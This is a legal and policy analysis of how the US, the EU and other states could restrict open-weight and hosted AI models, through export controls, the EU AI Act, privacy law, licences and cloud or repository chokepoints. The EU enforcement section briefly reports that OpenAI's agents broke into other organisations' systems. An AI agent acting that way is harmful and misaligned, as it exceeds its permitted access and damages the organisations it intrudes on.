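The June directive depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export, and lawyers dispute whether it is one. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, particular answers, and access to the model. The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but Anthropic's weights never left its servers, so controlling them would have affected foreign employees, not customers. Particular answers might also qualify if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. The letter, however, required a licence for the models and did not identify any such answers, so the government had to argue that access alone counted as an export.

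The Harvard Law Review essay finds that argument weak. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

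Commerce could reply that users can extract some of the technology through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But BIS excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with considerable work. By analogy, the possibility of distillation does not seem to make a chat session a release.

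In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's side from an export lawyer's point of view. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This describes the law's purpose fairly, but it does not show that answering a prompt transfers anything the regulations cover. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology.

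A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. It argued, among other things, that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

Giving someone a copy of a model's weights is probably a release, so export law applies more clearly to sharing weights than to giving access to the model. But once the developer makes the weights available to everyone, the exclusion for published material applies and the regulations no longer cover the file.

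### What Washington considered for Chinese open models

Proposals to ban Chinese models began soon after DeepSeek released R1. In early 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing AI models, including open ones, from China or exporting them to China. The bill has not become law.

Tech Policy Press reports that in the summer of 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, some administration officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Export controls would have been a strange choice, because the models were coming into the country. To keep them out, the administration would have needed Executive Order 13873, some other emergency measure or a new statute.

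People who wanted restrictions had different reasons. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development and that their dominance would end with the state providing AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that he misunderstood how markets create value, and that such claims steer policymakers towards the wrong tools for misuse. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, is more concerned about dependence, and compares free Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms business: a company gives away the weights and sells the services around them.

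The companies that opposed a ban argued in a letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, that American leadership depends less on one frontier model than on an open ecosystem that spreads AI through every sector. The administration had decided against the ban by September.

An executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary safety review, in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders were unsure which models it covered. It may not cover open-weight models.

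Tech Policy Press argues against such an exemption. It agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but thinks developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks as other developers do. An exemption would be hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall, although a voluntary American review does not bind Moonshot or Z.ai.

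The US government has gone furthest in restricting its own use of Chinese models. In 2025 the Navy, NASA and other agencies told staff not to use DeepSeek, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to remove the company's AI from its systems. Such bans are legally simpler than a general one because the government is acting as a customer. They leave the general public free to download the models, but they can also affect contractors, who may find it easier to drop a model altogether than to keep it away from government work.

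### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment is one of the main legal obstacles to a release restriction. Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency, and Cremean expects courts to uphold those decisions. A developer challenging an order would therefore probably rely heavily on the Constitution.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, holding that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. They also objected that officials had almost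 unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court checking their decisions. But the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government then relaxed its rules, and the decision never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The government let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

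Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because people use source code to communicate with each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a clear claim to count as pure speech. Under that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, that weights may have some First Amendment protection but that this does not make every safety law invalid.

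Rozenshtein's comparison is convincing when applied to reading, since nobody learns an idea by looking through a billion parameters. But researchers do learn from published weights by experimenting on them, and a court could see that as an exchange of scientific information. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and not its weights, but they still classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

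A ban on foreign models may also conflict with Americans' First Amendment right to receive information, even though a Chinese company operating in China has no First Amendment rights of its own. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that this right applies to AI outputs regardless of their source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

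The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok statute in January 2025, mainly because the app could collect data on 170 million American users for a company under Chinese control. That reasoning would apply to a chatbot running on DeepSeek's own servers, but it fits a self-hosted copy poorly because the copy need not send anything to its developer. The government would need another justification to restrict self-hosted copies, such as evidence that the model helps attackers or contains a hidden flaw.

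*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, without first settling whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor has to decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a ban in place, and prove that the ban is justified. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. A licensing law that included them would be easier to defend, but the government would have to test a model and prepare its evidence within a short, fixed period.

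### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more narrowly that they work only where physical chokepoints exist. Inspectors can track a machine by its serial number but have no comparable way to track a file.

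Chips are physical, few companies make the most advanced ones, and export law plainly covers them. In November 2026, BIS extended its controls to some chips in foreign data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Such controls can slow the training of a future model or limit how many people a company can serve, but they do not remove weights that are already public.

R Street's position is too strict, however. The June directive involved no physical goods, yet it took two models offline worldwide within hours because one company controlled all access to them. BIS can similarly restrict the transfer abroad of weights that an American developer has not yet published, since the developer still holds the file and export law probably covers it. Requiring a licence to publish the weights would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, and under the current exclusion the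 regulations would stop covering the weights once they were public.

The US government could also restrict Chinese models through the American cloud companies that serve them. Export controls are poorly suited to this when the customers are American, because nothing leaves the country. An administration that wanted the companies to stop would more likely use Executive Order 13873, and it would have to defend that order against challenges under both the Berman Amendment and the First Amendment.

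## What can the European Union and other importing countries do about a foreign model?

A country that cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights can still set conditions for doing business on its territory. It can require the developer to test the model, disclose its training data or protect users' privacy, and it can fine a developer that refuses or bar it from the market. The European Union relies heavily on this regulation by market access because few foreign companies want to give up a single market of about 450 million consumers.

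A developer that gives its model away has less to lose from European restrictions, since Z.ai, for example, loses no revenue when someone in Lyon can't download its model for free. Europe's leverage comes from whatever the developer sells alongside the weights, such as an API or cloud hosting. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software in partnership with Alibaba's cloud division. That gives Alibaba a reason to stay on good terms with the EU that a developer without European customers lacks.

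### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems, such as chatbots or tools that screen job applicants, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The model rules apply to the "provider", usually the company that developed the model. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) explains that this includes providers outside the EU if they supply the European market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Every leading open-weight language model was trained with far more operations than that.

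The Act can apply to a model that is given away. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* quotes the definition of making a model available, which includes models that a company supplies free as part of its business. The Act's recitals mention direct downloads as one way of placing a model on the market. When a company like Z.ai uploads weights to a site that Europeans use, it has very probably placed the model on the market, even if it has no office or sales in Europe.

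Companies that modify a model can become providers too, particularly if they use more than a third of the original training compute, but few use that much. Quantising GLM-5.2, as Nvidia did, takes almost no training compute.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before that date, including DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

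### What the open-source exemption removes

The Act exempts some open models from part of these duties. CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions: a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public access to the model's architecture, parameters and usage information. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 should meet the first condition. Meta's Llama licence does not, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for permission.

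| Duty | Exempt open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security | No | Yes |

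An authorised representative is a person or firm in the EU that keeps the developer's documents and answers the Commission's questions. The exemption therefore removes the only contact inside the EU that the Act would otherwise guarantee. A Chinese developer of an exempt model must still provide a copyright policy and a data summary, but the Commission may have to request them from the developer in China.

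Many developers have not published a summary of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AIAL, found only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, although other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, also had recent models. Authors could learn from a summary whether a developer had used their work, but it would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks, the main safety worry about these models.

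The exemption for open models does not cover products built on them. A company that runs a chatbot on an open model must still tell users that they are talking to a machine. That company is often in Europe, where regulators can enforce the rule against it.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act's safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, the basis for this classification, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training compute is:

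training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and in many recent models they are a small fraction of the total. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has fewer parameters, 405 billion, but uses all of them for every token, and its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The column on 虎嗅网 equates the threshold with roughly 70 billion parameters, which would wrongly place DeepSeek-V3 above it.

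A compute threshold favours efficient developers, and many of the Chinese laboratories are efficient because they are short of chips. The Commission can make up for this by designating a model below the threshold, on grounds that include its capabilities, the quality of its training data and its number of registered users. The number of registered users is nearly useless for open weights, because people who download a file do not register with the developer. Cyber capability would be a stronger ground. The Commission might designate a model such as GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks in August, however much compute its training used.

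Once a model has this status, the open-source exemption no longer applies. The developer must evaluate the model, have testers try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Z.ai could test a model before uploading it as well as Anthropic could, but it would struggle with the duties that continue afterwards. Anthropic can check its logs to see how someone misused Claude, while Z.ai has no logs from a copy running on somebody else's server. Protecting weights from theft is also pointless once they are public, so the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, ends the security commitment when the weights are published.

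For open-weight models, these rules provide nearly all of their safety benefit before the weights are uploaded. But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's permission before release, so a company can publish a model and argue about its status later.

### What the Commission can order, and what it has done

Only the Commission can enforce the model rules, which it does through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, six days after Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights, but the rules had already applied for almost a year. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change these powers.

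According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the European Commission can demand documents and test a model or have someone else test it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers or for refusing access to the model. Its most drastic power is in Article 93, under which it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

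So far the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law, and some developers of the most advanced models had to describe their security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. She said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published a data summary or had not answered informal questions, so some Chinese companies may well be among them.

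In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could recall models "in extreme cases", but no recall followed. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 93 against any model, open or closed.

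If the Commission did this with GLM-5.3, its request would go to Z.ai, which could delete its own copy from Hugging Face and stop selling API access to Europeans. But Z.ai could not delete someone else's copy on a server in Milan. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the product returned, taken out of service or disabled, and Z.ai can do none of these to a file it no longer controls. The request by itself also would not oblige a European company to stop using its copy, because Article 93 is addressed to providers. The Commission would need other companies' cooperation, or another law, to go further.

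Z.ai might also refuse. The Commission could then fine it, but collecting the money would be difficult if the company had few assets in Europe. Alibaba would have more to lose by refusing.

Regulators also have to act quickly, because interest in a new open model lasts only about six weeks. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

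### Italy, South Korea and Germany against DeepSeek

Privacy regulators acted much faster in 2025, when DeepSeek's app suddenly became popular. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), which reviews a year of these cases, shows that the regulators targeted the company's handling of personal data. None of the three measures below covered the weights.

| | Italy | South Korea | Germany (Berlin) |
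|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Order to stop processing Italian users' data, January 30 | Requested pause in downloads from February 15, then corrective recommendations on April 24 | Request to remove the app or comply, May 6, then notices to Apple and Google on June 27 |
| Legal ground | EU data protection law (GDPR) | Personal Information Protection Act | GDPR, and the EU's Digital Services Act for the notices |
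| App | DeepSeek had already removed it from Italian stores | No new downloads until April 28 | Stayed in both stores |
| DeepSeek's online service | Covered by the order | Existing users kept access | Stayed available |
| Weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on January 28 what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. But its website still worked in Italy, and people who had already registered could still use the service. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was serving Italians and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. It objected, among other things, that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis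 for each use of the data. The ban was still in force a year later.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy did. It found that DeepSeek had sent data, including the text of prompts, to other companies without consent. One of them was Volcano Engine, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek took its app down at the regulator's request, appointed a local representative and published a Korean privacy policy. It then accepted the regulator's recommendations, which included deleting the transferred data, and brought the app back after ten weeks. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement.

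Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, had the least success. When DeepSeek did not comply with her request, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider such notices but not to agree with them, and neither company removed the app. Her legal argument was also open to doubt because it relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data out of Europe. Christakis and Raj point out that, according to guidelines from Europe's own data protection board, those rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users. Other parts of the GDPR still apply, so a notice based on those might have been harder to reject.

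The paper also finds that regulatory friction kept DeepSeek's share low in the West, while its downloads worldwide rose 960% in the nine months after R1. Habit and competition from ChatGPT probably explain part of the low Western share, since it was also low in countries such as Germany, where the app was never removed from app stores.

### Why privacy law mostly misses the weights

Data protection law worked against the app because DeepSeek received what people typed into it. Someone who runs R1 on their own server sends DeepSeek no data. The Garante's order left Italian companies free to download the weights and offer their own chatbots, as long as they handled their customers' data lawfully.

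European regulators may be able to use data protection law against the weights themselves. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that some models contain personal data from their training because users can extract it. If a developer trained such a model unlawfully, a company that uses it may also be breaking the law, and a regulator could in some cases order the company to delete it. A regulator could use this power against a European company holding a copy of R1, whereas an order against DeepSeek does not bind that company. But the regulator would have to show that the particular model contained personal data, and then find everyone who had it.

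Governments have more freedom to restrict models on their own computers. Australia, Belgium, the Czech Republic and several other countries banned DeepSeek from official devices or systems, mainly because they feared that data would reach the Chinese state. The US Energy Department went further by explicitly including downloadable weights in its ban, reasoning that a model can have flaws even when it sends no data abroad.

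Others have treated self-hosting as the solution. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, suggested that DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks, even though the finance ministry had told its staff to avoid such tools on office computers. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by October 2026 EU agencies were testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure. A general European ban on those weights looks unlikely while the EU's own agencies are considering using them.

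### Licences that exclude Europe

Some developers have responded to regulation by writing licences that exclude the regulated territory. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, withheld rights to the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same exclusion, which applied to every model because all of them were multimodal.

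The exclusion does not match how the AI Act classifies risk. It applied to Llama 3.2's vision model with 11 billion parameters but not to Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Meta had told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its main complaint was about how the GDPR applies to training on Europeans' data. The announcement also served Meta as lobbying by giving European politicians an example of what Europe might lose under strict rules.

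Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it also forbids using the model's outputs there. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so that law cannot fully explain the exclusions. Privacy and copyright are more likely concerns, though Tencent gives no reason in the licence.

Such terms stop some use, since a bank or carmaker with a legal department will not build a product on a model it has no right to use. But they do not stop downloads. Someone in Paris can download a Hunyuan file from a public repository as easily as someone in Singapore, or get a copy that another user has re-uploaded. Only the developer can enforce the licence, and a developer that wrote the term to avoid European regulators has little reason to pursue European hobbyists. A lawsuit against someone who never accepted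 the licence might also fail, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

The clearest effect of excluding European use is on who answers to the Commission. If an American software company builds a foreign model into a product and sells it in Europe, the model's developer normally remains the provider. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company selling the product becomes the provider. Tencent's blanket exclusion seems to meet that test. Meta's is less certain, because it expressly allows Europeans to use finished products. Where the exclusion works, the company selling the product must document the model and summarise its training data, even though it did not train the model and may have no way of finding out what was in the data.

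## Can repositories and cloud providers enforce a restriction?

A company that owns a server can delete any copy of an open-weight model stored on it, including copies the model's developer has no power to delete. A government that cannot compel a foreign developer to comply might therefore enforce a restriction more effectively by regulating the companies that store and run the model.

Most organisations that use a large open-weight model either download it from one of a few repositories or pay a hosting company to run it for them. A legal duty on those companies could therefore end most lawful commercial use of a model without anyone having to police individual users. This is the chokepoint argument. Governments already use banks in this way against money laundering, and they make airlines check passengers' identities. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed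 a similar role for companies that supply computing power, and much of the later research builds on it.

How well the argument works depends on what the company sells. Hugging Face stores files. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models that Amazon has loaded itself. Amazon also rents out machines on which customers can run whatever they like, and it knows much less about what they are doing there.

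| Provider | What it can see | What a government could order | What is hidden from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Public files, uploaders' accounts, download requests | Remove a file, refuse new uploads of it, check downloaders' identities, block countries | Who is behind an anonymous download, the contents of encrypted files, later use of a copy |
| Seller of access to a named model | The model, the customer's account, the volume of use and, technically, prompts and answers | Stop serving the model, identify customers, report heavy use | The people behind a reseller or a customer's own app |
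| Cloud that rents out machines | Account and payment details, chips and hours used, power and network traffic | Identify customers, close accounts, report large workloads | Which model is running, prompts and answers |

### How concentrated is the market?

American companies provide most of the world's cloud computing. The market researcher Synergy Research Group estimated that in 2025 Amazon had about 30% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Alibaba, the largest provider from outside the United States, had about 4%. These shares cover every kind of cloud computing, including ordinary websites and databases, so they are only a rough guide to who runs AI models. Heim and colleagues list nine leading "hyperscalers", companies with enormous data centres, of which six are American and three (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) are Chinese.

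Hosting open-weight models is a less concentrated business, because a company can enter it with a modest number of rented chips. OpenRouter alone had 131 providers in 2026. Its traffic shares are grouped by each model's developer, not by the company running the model. Much of DeepSeek's 46% share of open-weight tokens may therefore have been processed on American servers rather than in China, and an American order would stop that traffic. The US government could also order OpenRouter, an American company, to drop a model from its marketplace.

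Among repositories, Hugging Face is the obvious target. Alibaba's ModelScope, the main alternative for Chinese models, is outside Washington's practical reach.

### What a repository can do

A repository holds the model file, so it can see more of the model than anyone else in the chain except the developer. It can calculate a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and use it to find every identical copy on its site. Altered copies are harder to recognise. Many uploaders state which model they started from, which helps identify these copies when the uploader is not trying to hide anything. But at the rate Hugging Face reported for Qwen, moderators enforcing a ban on that family would have to judge about 200 new repositories every day. The order would also have to specify which derived models it covered.

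In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. An order against a leading model would face the same problem on a much larger scale unless it came within days of release.

A government could also leave the file online and require the repository to identify downloaders. Developers on Hugging Face can already make users log in and share contact details before downloading a model, as Meta has done with Llama. Most open models don't require a login, and Hugging Face may know little more about a downloader than an IP address. Checking a passport or company registration for each download would be a big change, and it would stop being useful as soon as one approved user shared the file elsewhere.

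Companies keep their own modified models in private repositories, so a host required to search those repositories would have to scan its customers' confidential files. If a customer encrypts a file before uploading it, the host can delete the file but cannot tell what it is.

Blocking a country mostly moves its users to another site. People in mainland China have needed a virtual private network to reach Hugging Face since 2023. They use ModelScope or unofficial mirrors of Hugging Face instead.

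### Companies that sell access to a named model

A restriction on serving a model is easiest to enforce against companies that sell access to it by name. These companies know which models they serve, so they need no detection technology to obey an order to stop. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 to their model catalogues within two months of its release in January 2025, and they could remove a model as quickly.

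To find businesses that sell a product without naming the model inside it, a regulator would need the power to demand records. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advised companies to keep an inventory of every model they run, with its source, version, file hashes and hosting location. A company with such an inventory could comply with an order in an afternoon, and an inspector could check the list against the company's machines.

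Identifying customers is harder for a host than removing a model. Cloud companies that rent out large clusters for training have a few big customers on long contracts. Someone who buys access to a finished model may need only an email address and a payment card, and may then use a program to send thousands of small requests an hour. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies this difference as a main obstacle to know-your-customer rules for inference, which means running a trained model. Even Anthropic, with one service and its own accounts, could not sort its users by nationality in June. When a request comes through a marketplace or another company's app, the host may know only the intermediary.

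A host processes prompts and answers on its own machines, so it could in principle check them for signs of an attack. Many hosts promise business customers not to store prompts or answers. A government could override such promises by law, but hospitals and law firms would then have a reason to stop using hosted models, even if they had no interest in a restricted one.

### Clouds that rent out machines

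A customer who rents bare machines installs the software and loads the weights. According to Heim and colleagues, the cloud company knows the customer's name, address and payment details, though a customer can falsify many of these. It also knows which chips the customer rented and for how long, which is almost impossible to falsify because the bill depends on it. It can measure power consumption and the traffic between machines, but by design it normally does not inspect the customer's code or data.

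They rated closing a customer's account as "highly feasible" because cloud providers do it routinely. Refusing to run a particular model was "currently not possible" without looking at the customer's code or data. A cloud provider can therefore obey an order to cut off a named company, but it cannot guarantee that none of its customers is running GLM-5.3.

Cloud providers can learn something about a workload from technical measurements, without inspecting its contents. Researchers at MIT collected such measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and classifiers trained on the data distinguished ten types of model architecture with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate could be far too high if each mistake sends an innocent customer's name to a regulator. Recognising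 a type of architecture is also much easier than recognising one model among many that share it. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that nobody had systematically tested these methods against customers who disguise their work.

Confidential computing might let clouds verify more without reading customers' data. Some recent chips have a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can issue a signed statement about what is running there, so a customer could prove that it was using a permitted model without revealing anything else. But the same protection stops the cloud from checking directly. A customer with something to hide would not offer the proof unless the cloud required it from everyone as a condition of service. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these techniques still needed validation in real use, and *Comprehensive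 AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says that private monitoring of such customers might still require technical advances.

### Why rules designed for training miss serving

Heim and colleagues focused mainly on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and the few companies that could afford to train them. They proposed that cloud providers act as "securers" that protect models from theft, "record keepers", "verifiers" of customers' claims, and "enforcers" that withdraw computing power from those who break the rules. Their analysis excluded companies that sell access to ready-made models. Most of their proposals depend on the scale of training, but running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

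*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total use to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. They would calculate it from billing and usage records:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Take a customer who rents machines to run Kimi K3. A compressed version that stores each of the 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits takes up about 1.4 terabytes. It fits on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with room left for users' requests. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If the customer ran all 32 at 40% utilisation for a year, the total would be:

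10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) × 32 ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for training at 10^26 operations, about 250 times as much. Running one of the strongest open-weight models for a year would take a tiny fraction of that threshold.

A lower threshold would catch this customer, along with many biologists, film studios and startups. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests a threshold for inference instead. Cloud providers would report unapproved customers who use more compute to run a model, by some margin, than its developer used to train it. This is meant to catch people who get unusual abilities out of a model by letting it work for a very long time. It would do little against ordinary serving of a banned model. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so a customer running it on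 the same 32 chips would need about eight years to use as many.

Customers can also split serving across providers much more easily than training. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to hide a large training run this way, because each new generation of models needs roughly ten times the compute of the last. To stay under a threshold set just above current models, the developer would need more than ten large providers working together. Copies of a finished model don't need to work together, so a customer can run one with each of five cloud providers, and none of the five will see anything unusual unless they share records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore says its audits would probably need an information-sharing platform, which would raise questions about privacy and competition law.

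*Beyond Training* also describes an argument by a researcher named Alexander that capable open-weight models make control through computing power "partly obsolete", because people no longer depend on a few cloud providers to run them. This is right for a small group that needs one or two copies of a model, but less convincing for a company with millions of users. Such a company needs thousands of chips, usually has a contract and a public name, and could not easily pose as another kind of business, such as a film studio.

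### Customer checks for American clouds

The United States has been trying to write know-your-customer rules for cloud providers since January 19, 2021, when President Trump issued Executive Order 13984. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It targeted hackers who rent American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train powerful models.

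On January 29, 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule based on both orders. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), it would mainly have required companies that rent out computing infrastructure to run a customer identification programme for foreigners and to report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The rule would also have bound the companies' resellers around the world, and Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* points out that it included powers to bar individual foreigners or whole countries. Critics said it would do little against hackers while harming privacy and American cloud providers' sales.

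The proposal has stalled. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order survives, and the White House listed it when extending the national emergency over cyberattacks in March 2026. But FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final rule, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the measure as a proposal. American cloud providers therefore appear to have no general federal duty to identify their foreign customers, beyond what sanctions law and their own fraud checks require.

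Even if the rule had been in force, it would have had limited value against open-weight models. A foreign customer running downloaded weights would have had to show identification, but the cloud provider would have had no training run to report. American customers would not have had to show identification.

The US government has since required customer checks for some chip export licences instead. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applicants must show that the buyer will screen its remote users, and must list any who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or six other places.

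The rule BIS issued in November 2026 goes further. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and that the new rule only narrows that position. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, which is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers later. It formally abolished the export classification for closed model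 weights that the Biden administration had created, so a future administration would have to write a new one.

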